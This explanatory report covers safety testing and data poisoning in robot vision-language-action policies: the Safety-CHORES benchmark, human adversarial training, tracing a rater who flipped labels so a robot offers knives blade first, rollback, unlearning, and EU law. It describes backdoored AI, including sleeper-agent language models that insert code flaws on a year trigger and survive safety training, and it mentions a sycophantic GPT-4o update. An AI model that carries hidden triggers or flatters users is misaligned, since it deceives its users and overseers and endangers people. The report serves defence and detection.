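Researchers can run many more trials in simulation than in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, Safety-CHORES, for their work on SafeVLA. The benchmark places robots in computer-generated houses with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, blind spots, groups of fragile objects, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

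*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* used 532 of these episodes for each method and version of the robot's policy. It counts an attempt as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any violations. This is stricter than reporting success and safety separately. If a robot completes 80% of its tasks and avoids violations in 80% of its attempts, its rate of safe success could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also focuses on the gap between success and safety.

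Good test scores need careful interpretation. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* chose its method's settings using about 10% of the episodes in each type of task, then reported results on the full sets. If the full sets include those episodes, the method had a small advantage. Even if a robot committed no violations in all 532 episodes, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. Safety-CHORES also mainly tests for collisions and disturbed objects, so a robot with a backdoor for knife handovers could score very well on it.

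Li and colleagues describe other, separate groups of benchmarks for deliberately misleading inputs, attempts to talk a robot into harmful behaviour, and monitoring while the robot works. They think safety benchmarks have fallen behind what the models can do. A developer worried about bad trainers should add tests of the specific behaviour those trainers could have taught, such as which way the robot points a blade.

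### People who try to make the robot fail

People can find weaknesses that random tests miss, and a robot can learn from their attempts. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, asked 25 people to make a simulated Baxter robot drop things, without telling them that the robot was learning.

Each person worked with one of five objects. Whenever the robot grasped it, the person chose one of six directions and tried to pull the object away. The robot received a reward of

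$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot failed to grasp the object} \\ 1 & \text{if it kept hold of the object} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if the person pulled the object away} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for losing the object. A session lasted about ten minutes. The researchers then tested each policy 50 times, applying a force in a random direction after each grasp. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot kept hold of the object, with the human results averaged over five people.

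| Object | Robot practised alone | Program pulled the object | Person pulled the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| Average | 26% | 47% | 47% |

Practice against people helped most with the bottle and the stick, which the robot could easily lift with an unstable grip. When it practised alone, it counted those grips as successes. A person who pulled the object away exposed the weakness, and the robot looked for a better grip.

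The people did no better on average than a program that learned which way to pull. Duan and colleagues had expected them to do better because they understood the shapes of the objects. On the bottle, almost any pull worked, so knowing its shape hardly mattered. At least one participant also started helping the robot by avoiding difficult pulls. In a smaller test with all five objects in varied positions, one of the researchers acted as the opponent. After training against the researcher, the robot kept hold in 34% of attempts, compared with 22% after training against the program. A skilled opponent may therefore be more useful than an ordinary one, though this comparison involved only one person.

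The participants' hostile pulls were useful because the program treated them as attacks and lowered the reward whenever one succeeded. If it had treated each pull as a helpful correction, it might have learned to let go. A company could use the same idea with knives by paying people to look for situations in which the robot offers the blade, then training it on those situations with a heavy penalty for doing so. The testing and training should use simulation or a blunt dummy knife, since the testers are trying to cause accidents.

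### Finding and removing a bad lesson

If a robot starts offering knives blade first, the company needs to find out what in its training caused this. This is much easier if every label and recording is stored with the trainer's identity, the date and the version of the guidelines, and if the company has kept a list of the data used to train each version of the policy.

In the earlier poisoning example, 11 of 20 knife labels favoured the blade after an attacker flipped nine. Suppose the records show that one rater supplied those nine, while the other raters chose the blade in two of the remaining 11 comparisons, or 18%. If that rater had the same 18% chance of choosing the blade each time, the probability of nine such choices in a row would be about one in five million. This would be strong evidence that the rater was the source of the problem, but the rater may have misunderstood the instructions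 rather than intended harm. Records are less useful if one attacker uses many accounts or if the training platform changes the labels after people submit them.

The company can also test a suspicion by retraining the robot without some of the data. With 50 trainers and one culprit, it could remove the data from half of them, see whether the behaviour disappears, and keep halving the group of suspects. This takes about six rounds of retraining, compared with up to 50 if it tested one trainer at a time. It works less well if several trainers taught the same behaviour, because the robot may still learn it from those whose data remains.

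Restoring an earlier version of the policy is the fastest repair. It removes everything the policy learned after that version, if the saved copy is intact. This worked in a widely used product when OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update. But the company also loses later improvements, and the fault may be older than it seems. A backdoor could enter the training data in March and go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger in June. Once engineers know the trigger, they can try it on each saved version to find the last clean one. They must then delete the bad data before training again, or the robot will relearn the behaviour. If the problem was in the original demonstrations, there may be no clean version to restore.

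Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data while keeping everything else the model has learned. The reliable way is to retrain from a clean starting point without the bad data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Developers can reduce the computation by splitting the data among several models, so that they only have to retrain the one that used the bad data. This is hard to apply to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is normally a single network trained on all the data.

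Faster methods adjust the existing network, and Li and colleagues include them among the defences for VLAs. In 2024, however, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that several such methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image and language models. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues built language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this backdoor. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Robots may respond differently, but a company shouldn't assume that training on a few hundred good handovers will remove a harmful behaviour. It should test the repaired robot with the trigger present.

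### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) or of pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

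These duties apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk, so a robot isn't automatically covered. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly fits a hacker who changes labels, but it fits a paid rater less easily because the company has authorised the rater to supply labels.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, deals with learned behaviour more directly. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, its control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Manufacturers have to enable software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The regulation also requires protection against accidental or deliberate corruption of safety-critical software and data. It was originally due to apply from January 2027. The EU amended its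 rules in 2026, so manufacturers need to check the current texts to see which duties apply to a particular robot and when they start.

A blade-first handover could satisfy the rule about task and movement space, because the robot would be doing its assigned task in its usual place. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to include the blade's direction in the definition of the task. The required records might show what a safety system decided during an accident, but not necessarily which trainer's labels taught the robot to offer the blade. To identify that trainer, the manufacturer would also need to keep its training records.
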